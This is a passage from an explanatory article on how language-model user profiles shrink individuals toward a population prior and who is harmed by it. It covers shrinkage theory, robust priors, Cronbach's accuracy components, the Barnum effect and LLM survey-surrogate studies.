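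$$n\,(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2) \le \sigma^2$$

In the running example, the prior helps anyone within 1.41 units of its centre, however long their record. For someone two units away, it helps with one observation, neither helps nor hurts with two, and hurts with more, though the harm becomes tiny when the record is very long.

As a rough guide, the prior in the New York results had stopped helping by 100 cases, or 12.5 for each of the eight coefficients being estimated, compared with 2.5 at 20 cases. A choice between two answers usually provides less information than a sale price, so a good prior about preferences could stay useful for more cases.

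The models tended to report how a feature is related to the outcome on its own, instead of its effect when the other features stay the same. They could easily make the same mistake with preferences. Suppose people often choose longer answers because those contain more examples. A model might conclude that people like length, even if they would choose the shorter of two answers with the same examples.

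But tests on regression coefficients can't show whether a model knows what the users of a particular assistant want. Each of these problems has one set of true coefficients, and people have written a great deal about what makes houses expensive. Preferences differ from person to person, so even a perfect guess at the average will be wrong for most individuals. The average may also never have appeared in any text. When Zou and Liu removed the feature names, Claude Opus 4.7 guessed zero for every coefficient, which suggests that its useful guesses depended on recognising the subject.

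The audit also used Bayes' rule to combine the language model's guess with the data. A summariser has to both make the guess and weigh it against the data when it writes a profile, and a model that guesses the average well may still give that guess too much or too little weight.

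## Who is served worse by the prior, and can the harm be limited?

A good prior lowers the average error over all users but can increase the error for some of them. To find out whose error grows and by how much, we have to work out the formula for average error for one person at a time.

### One person's expected error

Take a user whose true preference is $\theta$, and suppose a system pulls the average of their record toward $\mu$ with weight $B$. The pull shifts the estimate by $B(\mu-\theta)$ on average, always in the same direction. The noise left in the record adds a variance of $(1-B)^2 s$. The expected squared error is therefore

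$$B^2(\theta-\mu)^2 + (1-B)^2 s$$

Without shrinkage it would be $s$. Shrinkage hurts this person if $B^2(\theta-\mu)^2$ is greater than $s-(1-B)^2s$, which equals $B(2-B)s$. Dividing by $B^2$ and substituting $B = s/(s+\tau^2)$ gives the reverse of Zou and Liu's condition for when a prior helps:

$$(\theta-\mu)^2 > s + 2\tau^2$$

In the running example, where $\mu=0$, $\tau=1$ and $\sigma=2$, a user with four observations has $s=1$. Shrinkage increases the expected error for anyone more than 1.73 from the mean, about 8% of a normal population. These users' errors rise by 0.43 on average, while the errors of the other 92% fall by 0.58. For a user at 3, shrinkage raises the expected error from 1 to 2.5.

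| Observations | Distance beyond which shrinkage hurts | Share of users hurt | Error at $\theta=3$, own average | Error at $\theta=3$, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 1% | 4 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 8% | 1 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 12% | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 1.45 | 15% | 0.1 | 0.157 |

As records grow, shrinkage hurts more people, but each of them less. With forty observations, about 15% are worse off, but even someone at 3 has an error of only 0.157, compared with 0.1 without shrinkage. The share never rises above 16%, because the limit can't fall below $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$.

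These figures assume that the weight and the default value are both right. The harm depends on how far a person is from the default value in use, so a misplaced default harms more people, and unevenly. If the default is one unit too high and the weight is still one half, almost a quarter of users with four observations are worse off, and nearly all of them have low values. If the weight stayed at one half after forty observations, shrinkage would hurt 58% of users.

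The James–Stein formula, which estimates the weight from the data, has the same weakness. In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine of ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. The formula reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine, but the average error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

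Few people are unusual in all their preferences. Suppose a system estimates ten unrelated preferences, each from four observations. More than half of users will be far enough from the mean on at least one preference that shrinkage makes that estimate worse, but fewer than one in a thousand will have a larger total error than they would without shrinkage. More people would be worse off overall if those who are unusual in one preference also tended to be unusual in others.

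### Extreme traits and unusual members of a group

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested whether models predict people with extreme personalities as well as they predict people near the middle. They gave GPT-4 and three smaller open models the raw Facebook posts of 125 users, averaging about 870 words per user, with no written profile. Each model filled in a 60-question personality test as each user would. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five traits, then measured the error separately for the lowest quarter of users, the middle half and the highest quarter on each trait.

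The models were generally more accurate for people with middling scores than for people with very high or low ones, though sometimes they did well at one extreme and badly at the other. On openness to new ideas and experiences, GPT-4's predictions were off by 0.50 points on average when it answered one question at a time. The error was about 0.2 points for the highest-scoring quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. Drawing scores at random from a large survey population would have been more accurate for the lowest quarter.

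These lopsided errors suggest that GPT-4's default was too high, not that GPT-4 pulled everyone toward the middle of the scale. Half of the users scored 4.25 or more on openness, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open will be close for most people and far off for the few who aren't open.

However, larger errors for extreme people don't by themselves show that the prior hurt them, because even the best possible shrinkage estimate has larger errors for people far from the mean. The threshold above compares shrinkage with using the person's own record alone. That comparison isn't possible here, because nobody can turn Facebook posts into personality scores without assumptions about how people write. Di Cursi and colleagues instead compared the results with simple guesses based on population scores and with the same model's answers when it had no posts. The posts reduced GPT-4's average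 error on openness from 0.58 to 0.50, while Gemma's error rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.49. The models seem to have learned little from the posts, which left users with unusual traits largely dependent on the default. There were exceptions, such as agreeableness, where the posts helped GPT-4 most with the lowest-scoring quarter of users. All four models are also old by now.

Someone can be close to the average of the whole population and still be unusual for their age, education or occupation. Zhong and colleagues measured how well seven models' default answers matched those of 1,000 survey respondents, and also tested the models with a demographic description of each respondent. With these descriptions, the average correlation with the respondents' real answers rose by 0.03 to 0.27 for five models and fell for the other two.

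The descriptions also pulled the models' answers toward the typical answers of each demographic group. For 81% of respondents, GPT-5.1's predicted answers were closer to the centre of the respondent's group than the respondent's real answers were, and for Qwen2.5-72B the share was 83%. A randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about half the time, and Zhong and colleagues treat the excess over half as a loss of individuality.

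But a demographic description contains no information about how a person differs from others with the same description. The most accurate prediction is then the group's typical answer for everyone, which would score close to 100% on this measure, so a high rate is compatible with good prediction. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are clearer evidence of harm. Its answers were closer to the group's centre for 69% of respondents, but the description lowered the correlation between its answers and the real ones from 0.599 to 0.550.

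Zhong and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with invented conversations in which each respondent asked for advice about a career or investments. This weakened the pull toward the group in all seven models, but it didn't always improve accuracy. For GPT-5.1, the share of respondents with answers closer to the group's centre fell from 81% to 32%. The correlation between its answers and the real ones also fell, from 0.613 to 0.539 with career conversations and 0.574 with investment conversations, both below the 0.584 it reached with no information about the respondent.

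### Rare tastes and changing habits

Having a rare taste is different from being at one end of a scale. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer rated written profiles of their own taste. The study also measured how popular each participant's music was on Deezer. The profiles drew on 15 of each person's most-played tracks. Each participant rated 17 profiles, five of which belonged to other people, so the researchers could adjust for generous and harsh raters.

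Listeners with rare tastes did not rate their profiles clearly lower, whichever of the three models wrote them. Specialists, who listen to a narrow range of music, rated theirs higher. Someone who plays only one obscure genre is easier to describe from 15 tracks than someone who likes a little of everything. An atypical person's record can therefore be highly informative, and the summariser then needs its prior less.

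Profiles based on more rap tracks received lower ratings for all three models, even after the researchers adjusted for each listener's age, usual genres and degree of specialisation. Rap is a common taste, so people who like popular things can also be served poorly. The cause might be the models or the information attached to the tracks. The study had 64 participants, so the effect needs confirmation.

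When the researchers used the same profiles to recommend music, listeners with popular tastes got better recommendations. The prior in the profiles may be responsible, or the recommendation program may simply be better at finding popular tracks. Participants' ratings of the profiles were only weakly related to the quality of the recommendations, so a person may recognise themselves in a profile that doesn't lead to especially good recommendations.

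A person's behaviour can also be atypical because it changes. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,000 users of a service for films, television and sport. It compared two main ways of representing a user. The first converted the title and description of everything the user had watched into numbers, then averaged them. The second had a language model summarise the viewing history, then converted the summary into numbers in the same way. In both cases, an identical scoring program then ranked about 240,000 titles for each user.

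Sabouri and colleagues called a user an Explorer if nothing they watched in the final part of their history had appeared in the earlier part. About 18% of users were Explorers. For the other users, the top ten recommendations based on the written summaries included 32% fewer of the titles they went on to watch, but for Explorers they included 19% more. The 19% gain wasn't statistically significant, but the 9.5% gain in the top hundred was.

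So the written summary served the minority better here, and shrinkage theory may explain why. If a person's tastes change, their old record predicts their future choices less well, so a good estimate should rely more on the prior. If the correlation between people's past and future preferences is $\rho$, the best weight on the person's own record is $\rho(1-B)$ instead of $1-B$. With four observations and a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the mean rises from one half to three quarters.

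Sabouri and colleagues explain the result differently. In their view, a summary describes general themes, which apply to new titles, whereas the numerical average stays close to the titles a user has already watched. Explorers also tended to have shorter histories, and a prior should help more when there is less history to use. A short history also contains fewer late choices, so it is less likely to include a repeat. Some users may therefore have been labelled Explorers because they had little data, not because their tastes were changing.

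The summaries also led the service to recommend more popular titles and a narrower range of them. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top ten fell by about 80%. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that language models know more about popular titles because people write more about them. The effect could come from the summariser, the program that converted the summaries into numbers, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Viewers whose favourites are rarely watched are less likely to see them recommended, although the study did not measure accuracy separately for viewers with rare tastes.

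Using written summaries for Explorers and numerical averages for everyone else would require the service to identify Explorers in advance, but the label depends on what people watch later. It correlated only modestly with history length (−0.30) and variety of viewing (0.11), so any prediction would put many users in the wrong group. Explorers would also bear the whole shift toward popular titles.

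### Limiting how far the estimate moves

In 1971, Efron and Morris proposed a way to protect people who are far from the mean. Their method, called a limited-translation estimator, shrinks each estimate toward the mean as usual but never moves it more than a fixed distance from the person's own average.

Suppose this limit is one standard deviation of the noise. In the running example with four observations, it takes effect once a user's average is more than 2 units from the mean. The limit raises the average error over all users only from 0.50 to 0.53, so the system keeps most of the benefit of shrinkage. No user's expected error can exceed 2. With unlimited shrinkage, a user 5 units from the mean has an expected error of 6.5, and the error grows with distance.

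Limiting the shrinkage can also help with real data. For 18 baseball players, Efron and Morris calculated that ordinary shrinkage could make one player's expected error as much as 4.60 times that of his own early average. A limit of 0.68 standard deviations lowered this to 1.52 but gave up 20% of the expected reduction in error. The limit raised Roberto Clemente's estimate from 0.290 to 0.351, very close to the 0.346 he went on to hit.

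The limit made Thurman Munson's estimate worse, lowering it from 0.244 to 0.218. He had started badly but then hit 0.316. Clemente's early average was extreme mostly because he was exceptional, and Munson's mostly because he was unlucky, but 45 at-bats are too few to tell the two cases apart. Total squared error for the 18 players rose from 5.01 to about 5.8 with this limit, but fell to about 4.5 with a looser one.

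A system could apply the same idea to written profiles by using a profile to predict choices the person has already made, then asking for a revision if the predictions were too far from the record. But this works only for preferences that the record covers. Ana's choices give no evidence about practical examples, so the system couldn't use them to correct the summariser's guess.

Another approach is to replace the normal prior with one that has heavier tails. A normal prior gives very unusual people almost no probability, so the formula pulls every record toward the mean by the same fraction. Suppose instead that 95% of users come from the usual population and 5% from one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. With four observations, a user whose record averages 2 gets an estimate of about 1.03 instead of 1. A user whose record averages 5 gets 4.40 instead of 2.5, because such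 a record is far more likely to come from the varied minority.

*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) compares two heavy-tailed priors with the normal one. With a double exponential prior, the pull toward the mean stops growing once a record is far enough away, much as it does with a fixed limit. With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull eventually fades and the estimate approaches the person's own average.

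Both priors pull estimates near the centre harder than the normal prior does, so someone moderately unusual may lose more individuality. Pericchi and Perez report lower squared errors than the James–Stein formula on the baseball data. But they named "the Clemente problem" after one of the 18 players in that data and tested their solution on the same players, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well heavy tails would work elsewhere. An operator with many users could estimate the shape of the distribution from those users' records.

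### Using the average of a narrower group

A system can also pull each person toward the average of their group instead of the average of the whole population. Suppose the users in the running example belong equally to two groups with means of −0.6 and 0.6, and each group has a variance of 0.64. The overall variance is still 1. With four observations, shrinking toward the group's mean instead of the population's lowers the average error from 0.50 to 0.39. The share of users whom shrinkage hurts falls from 8% to 6%.

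However, shrinking toward the group's mean gives different people worse estimates. Someone at 1 in the lower group is one unit from the population mean, and ordinary shrinkage gives them an expected error of 0.50. They are 1.6 units from the group's mean, and the narrower group also gives that mean more weight, so their error rises to 1.10. Using their own record alone would be better, with an error of 1. The counter-stereotypical personas in MirageBench were meant to represent such people.

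Group averages should therefore come from data, and the record should still be able to override them. More information about someone doesn't guarantee this if that information is correlated with their group. In a small test by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 received a demographic description plus value information derived from the survey, which stood in for an assistant's memory. Adding the value information raised the share of respondents with answers closer to the group's centre from 81.4% to 93.3%. This information was correlated with the demographic groups, so it may have reinforced the description.

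### Marking guesses and asking the person

A profile can include the uncertainty of an estimate. For a user with four observations averaging 2, the shrinkage estimate is 1, and the true preference should lie between −0.39 and 2.39 with 95% probability. A summariser could write that the user may like longer answers than most people but could equally be average. Stating the uncertainty doesn't change the estimate, so it helps only if the reader acts on it, for instance by offering both a short and a long version.

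Such a range is also less reliable for atypical people. It contains the true value 95% of the time across all users, but only 41% of the time for a user at 3, because the estimate at its centre is usually too low. Priors with heavier tails can help here too. When Pericchi and Perez calculated 80% ranges for the players' later batting averages, Clemente's average fell inside his range with the heavy-tailed priors but outside it with the normal one. A language model's stated uncertainty may also be wrong, as Zou and Liu found with regression coefficients.

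Asking the user is more direct. Suppose a user's answer to one question about preferred length is as informative as sixteen recorded choices. Combining that answer with four recorded choices reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.2. The table shows how this changes the expected error for users with four recorded choices.

| Method | Average over all users | User at the mean | User at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
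| Own record alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shrinkage | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Shrinkage with a limit of one standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.78 |
| Shrinkage after one direct question | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The question helps everyone, and it helps the user at 3 most. It can also reveal preferences that don't show in someone's behaviour. One participant in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* loved Carioca funk and Afrobeat but seldom played either, mainly because they didn't know how to find good tracks. No summariser could have learned this from the listening record, and a recommendation service with this information would have been especially useful to them.

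But questions take people's time, and people may not describe their own preferences accurately. Ana might say she wants short answers and then be annoyed when one leaves something out. Questions are most worthwhile when people differ a lot, there is little record of the person's preferences, and a wrong guess would matter.

The model also has to act on what the user tells it. Di Cursi and colleagues tested this by giving models each user's true trait scores instead of the user's posts. GPT-4 then answered the personality test with relatively low errors for the users who scored lowest, in the middle and highest on extraversion and neuroticism, but its results on the other three traits were less consistent. The smaller models stayed close to the population baselines for at least one end of the scale on every trait. A weak model may therefore still give fairly ordinary answers to a user who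 accurately describes an unusual preference.

### When the average is still the best guess

An operator could reply that the harm threshold has little practical use because it depends on a true preference that nobody knows. If a user's four observations average 3, the best estimate in the running example is 1.5, with an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 2.75 for an estimate of 3. The earlier result that shrinkage hurts a user at 3 applies to people whose true preference is 3, while this calculation covers everyone whose record averages 3. Most of them have true preferences closer to the mean, and the operator can't tell them apart from the few who really are at 3.

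The reply is sound but incomplete. An operator that has to guess with no record can do no better than the population mean. Even with some evidence, the mean can be hard to improve on. In the baseball data, predicting the group's early average for every player gives a total squared error of about 5.7, compared with 17.56 from using each player's own average and 5.01 from shrinkage.

Shrinking estimates toward a common value fails when that value isn't the average of the people being served. GPT-4's errors on openness look like a case of this, and such errors harm more than just the people who are rare in the population. Shrinking also fails when the operator has other evidence. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an exceptional hitter, so he was not an unknown member of the group. Similarly, a user who has told an assistant that their tastes are unusual should no longer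 get the same prior as everybody else.

The reply also takes for granted that the operator wants the lowest average squared error. An operator might care more about large errors for people who are already far from the centre, and weight each squared error by some function $w(\theta)$ that grows with distance. The best estimate is then

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{E[w(\theta)\,\theta \mid \text{data}]}{E[w(\theta) \mid \text{data}]}$$

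where $E$ is the average over the preferences that remain possible given the data. Pericchi and Perez show that a suitable choice of $w$, combined with a normal prior, gives exactly the same estimates as a Cauchy prior with ordinary squared error. The weight is the Cauchy density divided by the normal density, so multiplying it by the normal prior leaves the Cauchy prior. An operator can therefore accept that the bell curve describes its users correctly and still have a reason to pull extreme records in less. Its average error will be somewhat higher, and whether the protection is worth that cost depends on what the errors do to the people concerned.

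## Why can a description that fits everyone score well?

If most people answer a question similarly, the average answer will usually be close to any one person's answer. A score that measures only closeness therefore can't show whether a profile describes one person or people in general. To tell the difference, researchers split each answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the deviation, which is the difference between the person's answer and that mean.

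### Three people and three questions

Suppose Ana and two other users, Ben and Cleo, rate from 0 to 100 how much they want each of three things from an assistant.

| | Accurate facts | Practical examples | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| Ben | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Cleo | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Item mean | 90 | 60 | 20 |

Predicting the mean answer to each question for everyone gives an average error of 6.7 points, or an accuracy of 93.3 if accuracy is 100 minus the average error. Although these predictions are the same for all three people, they correlate strongly with each person's answers across the three questions (0.96 for Ana and 0.99 for the other two), because all three care more about facts than about jokes.

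Another predictor might get the differences between people exactly right but be wrong about people in general. It uses 70, 60 and 40 as the typical answers, so it predicts 70, 50 and 50 for Ana. Its accuracy is only 86.7, and its correlation across questions is lower than the item mean's for each of the three people. On each question, however, it puts Ana, Ben and Cleo in the right order and the right distance apart, while the item mean can't order them.

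The item mean has a small unfair advantage in this table because it includes each person's own answer. Leaving that answer out lowers the accuracy to 90, which is still higher than 86.7. With hundreds of people, leaving it out would make almost no difference.

### Cronbach's four components

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to measure how well people understand each other. Typically, a judge guessed how another person had filled in a questionnaire, and researchers treated a close match as a sign of empathy or insight. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954), a technical report that became a well-known article in 1955, showed that such scores mix several things.

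Let $x_{pi}$ be person $p$'s answer to question $i$ and $y_{pi}$ the judge's prediction. Write $\bar{x}_p$ for the person's average answer, $\bar{x}_i$ for the item mean and $\bar{x}$ for the average of all answers, with the same notation for the predictions. The average squared error is then the sum of four components:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\underbrace{(\bar{y}-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{elevation}}
+\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_p\left[(\bar{y}_p-\bar{y})-(\bar{x}_p-\bar{x})\right]^2}_{\text{differential elevation}}\\
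&+\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_i\left[(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})-(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})\right]^2}_{\text{stereotype accuracy}}
+\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_{p,i}\left[y'_{pi}-x'_{pi}\right]^2}_{\text{differential accuracy}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x'_{pi} = x_{pi}-\bar{x}_p-\bar{x}_i+\bar{x}$ is what remains of an answer after removing how high this person answers in general and how high everyone answers this question. All four components are errors, so lower is better, even for the two with "accuracy" in their names. Elevation measures whether the judge uses the right part of the scale. Differential elevation measures errors about who gives higher answers overall, stereotype accuracy measures errors about which questions get higher answers, and differential accuracy measures errors about one person's answer to one question.

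For the two predictors in the example, the components are:

| Component | Item mean for everyone | Right deviations, wrong averages |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | 7.4 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 266.7 |
| Differential accuracy | 59.3 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 66.7 | 266.7 |

The item mean has the better total, but the components show that all of its error comes from missing how individuals differ from the average, whereas the other predictor gets only the average wrong.

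Even a fairly low error on differential accuracy doesn't prove that a judge can tell people apart. For a single question, this error depends on how much people really differ ($\sigma_x$), how much the judge's predictions differ ($\sigma_y$) and the correlation $r$ between the two:

$$\sigma_y^2+\sigma_x^2-2r\sigma_x\sigma_y$$

A judge with a correlation of 0.4 whose predictions vary as much as people do has an error of $1.2\,\sigma_x^2$. Treating everyone alike gives a lower error, $\sigma_x^2$. The error is lowest, at $0.84\,\sigma_x^2$, when the predictions vary only 0.4 times as much as people do. This is the same rule as for the digital twins, and Cronbach reached it by studying human judgement. He advised teachers who know little about how their pupils differ to use a method suited to the typical pupil. But because a judge can lower the error by saying less about individuals, the correlation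 is a better measure of what the judge knows about them.

Cronbach illustrated the problem with eight candidates for interviewing jobs, who interviewed one another and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions. The candidates differed consistently in how much they varied their predictions (a reliability of 0.79 across questions). This gave some of them consistently lower errors on differential accuracy (0.73), which could be mistaken for skill, but the correlations between their predictions and the truth were hardly consistent (0.18). Cronbach noted that eight people are too few for general conclusions.

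### Normative and distinctive accuracy

A later method, which the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz calls the social accuracy model, uses a regression to separate a match with the average person from a match with this person. In the same notation:

$$y_{pi} = a_p + N_p\,\bar{x}_i + D_p\,(x_{pi}-\bar{x}_i) + e_{pi}$$

The coefficient $N_p$ is normative accuracy, or how closely the predictions for person $p$ follow the item means. $D_p$ is distinctive accuracy, or how closely they follow this person's deviations from those means. The intercept $a_p$ allows for predictions that are too high or too low overall, and $e_{pi}$ is the remaining error. The model estimates the average of each coefficient and how much it varies from person to person.

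Across the three people in the example, predicting the item mean for everyone gives $N = 1$ and $D = 0$. The predictor with the right deviations but wrong averages has $N = 0.43$ and $D = 1$.

A regression on the person's answers alone would mix the two kinds of accuracy in a single slope. Lees, Young and Waytz (2022) make this point about people's beliefs about how others see them. Someone can guess well just by knowing how others see the average person. Lees and colleagues therefore start with the single-slope model and then add the average profile as a second predictor. When a regression includes both the person's raw answers and the item means, the slope on the answers is still $D$, but the slope on the item means is $N - D$.

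The two kinds of accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen people the goal of forming accurate impressions of others. The theory behind it predicts that they will notice more of what is unique to a person and rely less on what the average person is like. Their overall score could then stay the same, or even fall, while they learn more about the individual. For the same reason, a summariser could get better at describing individual users without scoring higher overall.

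### Asking people whether a profile fits them

A researcher might show people their profiles and ask whether the profiles are right, instead of using them to predict answers. But people can recognise themselves in a description that would fit almost anyone, which is called the Barnum effect.

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, showed with 39 psychology students that people can rate a generic description as an accurate description of themselves. The students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later each received a personality sketch with their own name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. On average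 they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

The students may have been right about the statements. Forer argued that almost every trait exists in everyone to some degree and that people differ in how much they have. A statement that leaves out the degree can be true of a person without distinguishing them from anyone else. In Ana's profile, "She likes clear structure and practical examples" could be such a statement. A claim that she likes examples more than four in five users do would be much easier to get wrong.

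Overall ratings were less informative than ratings of separate statements. Thirty-eight students accepted the statement about self-criticism, but only 12 accepted one about unrealistic aspirations. The student who accepted just five statements still gave the questionnaire a 4 as a test of personality. Forer found no significant relationship between how highly students rated the test and how many of its statements they accepted.

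In their review *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly note that clients may praise clinicians more for general interpretations than for accurate and specific ones. Training a summariser on users' ratings of their own profiles could similarly reward vague profiles, but training it on how well the profiles predict choices would not.

Forer had no genuine reports to compare with his sketch, so his demonstration doesn't show how much of a genuine report is specific to the person. Psychologists later tested this by mixing real reports with bogus ones. *The Barnum Effect in a Computerized Rorschach Interpretation System* (Prince and Guastello, 1990) examined a program that interpreted the Rorschach inkblot test. Four psychiatrists rated the accuracy of real and bogus reports for 12 of their own outpatients. The program's reports had only 5% "discriminating power" for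 any one patient, and 60% of its statements described characteristics typical of psychiatric outpatients. A study of 12 patients and one program is weak evidence about other systems, but ratings of the real reports alone would not have shown how little in them was specific to each patient.

### Language models against the item mean

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied the same idea to language models that answer surveys in place of particular people. They reviewed 52 empirical papers in favour of using models this way and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers.

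Ahn and colleagues then reanalysed four public datasets. The Megastudy is the 19-study project with digital twins. Twin-2K-500 contains 2,058 people's answers to more than 500 questions. SocSci210 combines 210 social science experiments, and the 2016 ANES is an American political survey. For each dataset, the model predicted a person's answers from a description of that person. In the Megastudy and Twin-2K-500, the full description came from the person's earlier survey records, including personality measures and economic preferences, rather than a freely written profile.

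Ahn and colleagues calculated each person's item mean using only other participants' answers to the same question. The accuracy scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a row, because the definition of accuracy differs between datasets. The last column gives the squared correlation, in percent, between the model's deviations and the person's.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
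|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. In Twin-2K-500, people who answered the same questions again matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.63. The item mean reached 92.6% of that figure, and the model reached 89.0%.

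However, the item mean is computed from human answers that the model never saw, so the model had to predict how people in general would answer as well as how this person would differ from them. A new question that nobody has answered has no item mean. A model that predicts individual differences well, like the second predictor in the example, could also score worse than the item mean if it is wrong about the average. The accuracy comparison therefore shows that general knowledge about people is enough to produce these scores, but the last column is better evidence of how poorly the models predicted individual differences.

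Errors about the average can still affect this measure. Ahn and colleagues calculated the model's deviations by subtracting the human item mean from its predictions, so any error in the model's average is included in every deviation. The second predictor in the example would score only 20%, even though it captures exactly how each person differs from the average. This mattered little in the Megastudy, where the score rose only from 4.44% to 5.70% when Ahn and colleagues subtracted the model's own average for each question instead.

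More information about the person improved the predictions only slightly. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variance with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full survey record. To test whether the 4.44% could be due to chance, Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among participants of the same study 10,000 times. The shuffled predictions never explained more than 0.036%, so the original predictions did capture something about the individuals.

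When the model always gave its most probable answer, a summary of each person's psychological measures scored 2.50%, well below the full record. When the model's answers included some randomness, the summary scored 3.69% and the full record 3.05%, so neither was clearly better overall. Newer models did no better with the full record, with GPT-5 scoring 2.19% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%.

### How much of a deviation is predictable?

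The model's score of 5.28% is low even after allowing for randomness in people's deviations. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions to separate the part of each deviation that stayed the same from the part that changed. The stable part made up 61.2% of the variance. If the rest is noise, no predictor could explain more than 61.2%, and the model explained about 9% of that.

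Ahn and colleagues then split the stable part in two. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, and this general tendency accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 points were specific to a person and a question, such as liking jazz more than most people do but liking cilantro less. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part.

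The model never received those earlier answers, so the 58% shows that the signal exists, but not that the model could have found it in the records. To estimate how much of the signal the records contain, Ahn and colleagues fitted a conventional regression, using other participants' data to learn how the records relate to each answer. It explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the Megastudy, two to three times as much as the language model but still far below the ceiling. Part of the language model's shortfall therefore comes from using the records poorly, though it had no answers from other people to learn from. Much of the rest probably comes from information the records lack.

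How much the model recovered also depended on the question. On ten questions about which policies people support, it recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions unrelated to policy, it recovered only 0.4 points, although the question-specific signal was nearly as large (49.7% of the variance, versus 55.7% for policy). ANES shows a similar contrast, with 21% of the variance explained for ideology and almost none for patriotism. A description of someone's background and politics helps predict answers that follow from them. But even a long description of Ana may not contain anything that indicates whether she likes practical examples.

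### Fine-tuning made people differ more but in the wrong ways

Two research teams fine-tuned their models (trained them further) on human answers. For the typical question in the Megastudy, this raised the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%. In Twin-2K-500, the spread of GPT-4.1-mini's predictions rose from 58% to 72%.

But the fine-tuned models were worse at predicting which people would give which answers. The question-specific signal they recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points in the Megastudy and from 5.67 to 0.52 in Twin-2K-500. Cronbach's formula shows that spreading predictions further apart increases the error unless their correlation with people's real differences is high enough, and here the correlation fell.

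The models also became worse at estimating the average human response. In the Megastudy, the average gap between the model's mean for an item and the human mean rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points. Poor instruction-following may have contributed, since the team that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reported that it followed instructions less well afterwards.

Fine-tuning can improve individual predictions for studies the model has already seen. In SocSci210, Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on 170 of the studies explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in those studies, but only 0.73% in the 40 held-out studies. GPT-4o-mini, without that fine-tuning, explained 1.77% in the held-out studies.

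### Item means for choices between answers

These datasets all consist of survey or experimental answers, but the same problem arises when developers test profiles by predicting which of two answers a user prefers, as they often do. If 80% of users prefer one answer, a reader that always picks it is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the user. The share of users who prefer each answer is the equivalent of the item mean here, and a profile contains information about the individual if a reader can use it to predict which users prefer the less popular answer.

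Subtracting the item mean requires many people to judge the same pair of answers. In a collection such as Chatbot Arena, users mostly ask their own questions, so each pair may have only one human choice and no item mean. The researcher then needs another way to estimate how well the reader would have predicted the choice without information about the user.

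## How much of the gain survives comparison with an empty or generic profile?

One way to measure how much a profile helps is to run the same reader on the same choices twice, once with the person's profile and once with either no profile or a text that is the same for everyone. How to interpret the difference in scores depends on what the reader gets in place of the profile.

### Four controls

With an empty profile, the reader gets the request and the usual instructions but nothing about the person, so it falls back on its own default. This control is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret, because Ana's profile could improve the score for any of three reasons. It contains facts about her, it contains statements that are true of most people, and the mere presence of a profile may lead the reader to answer differently.

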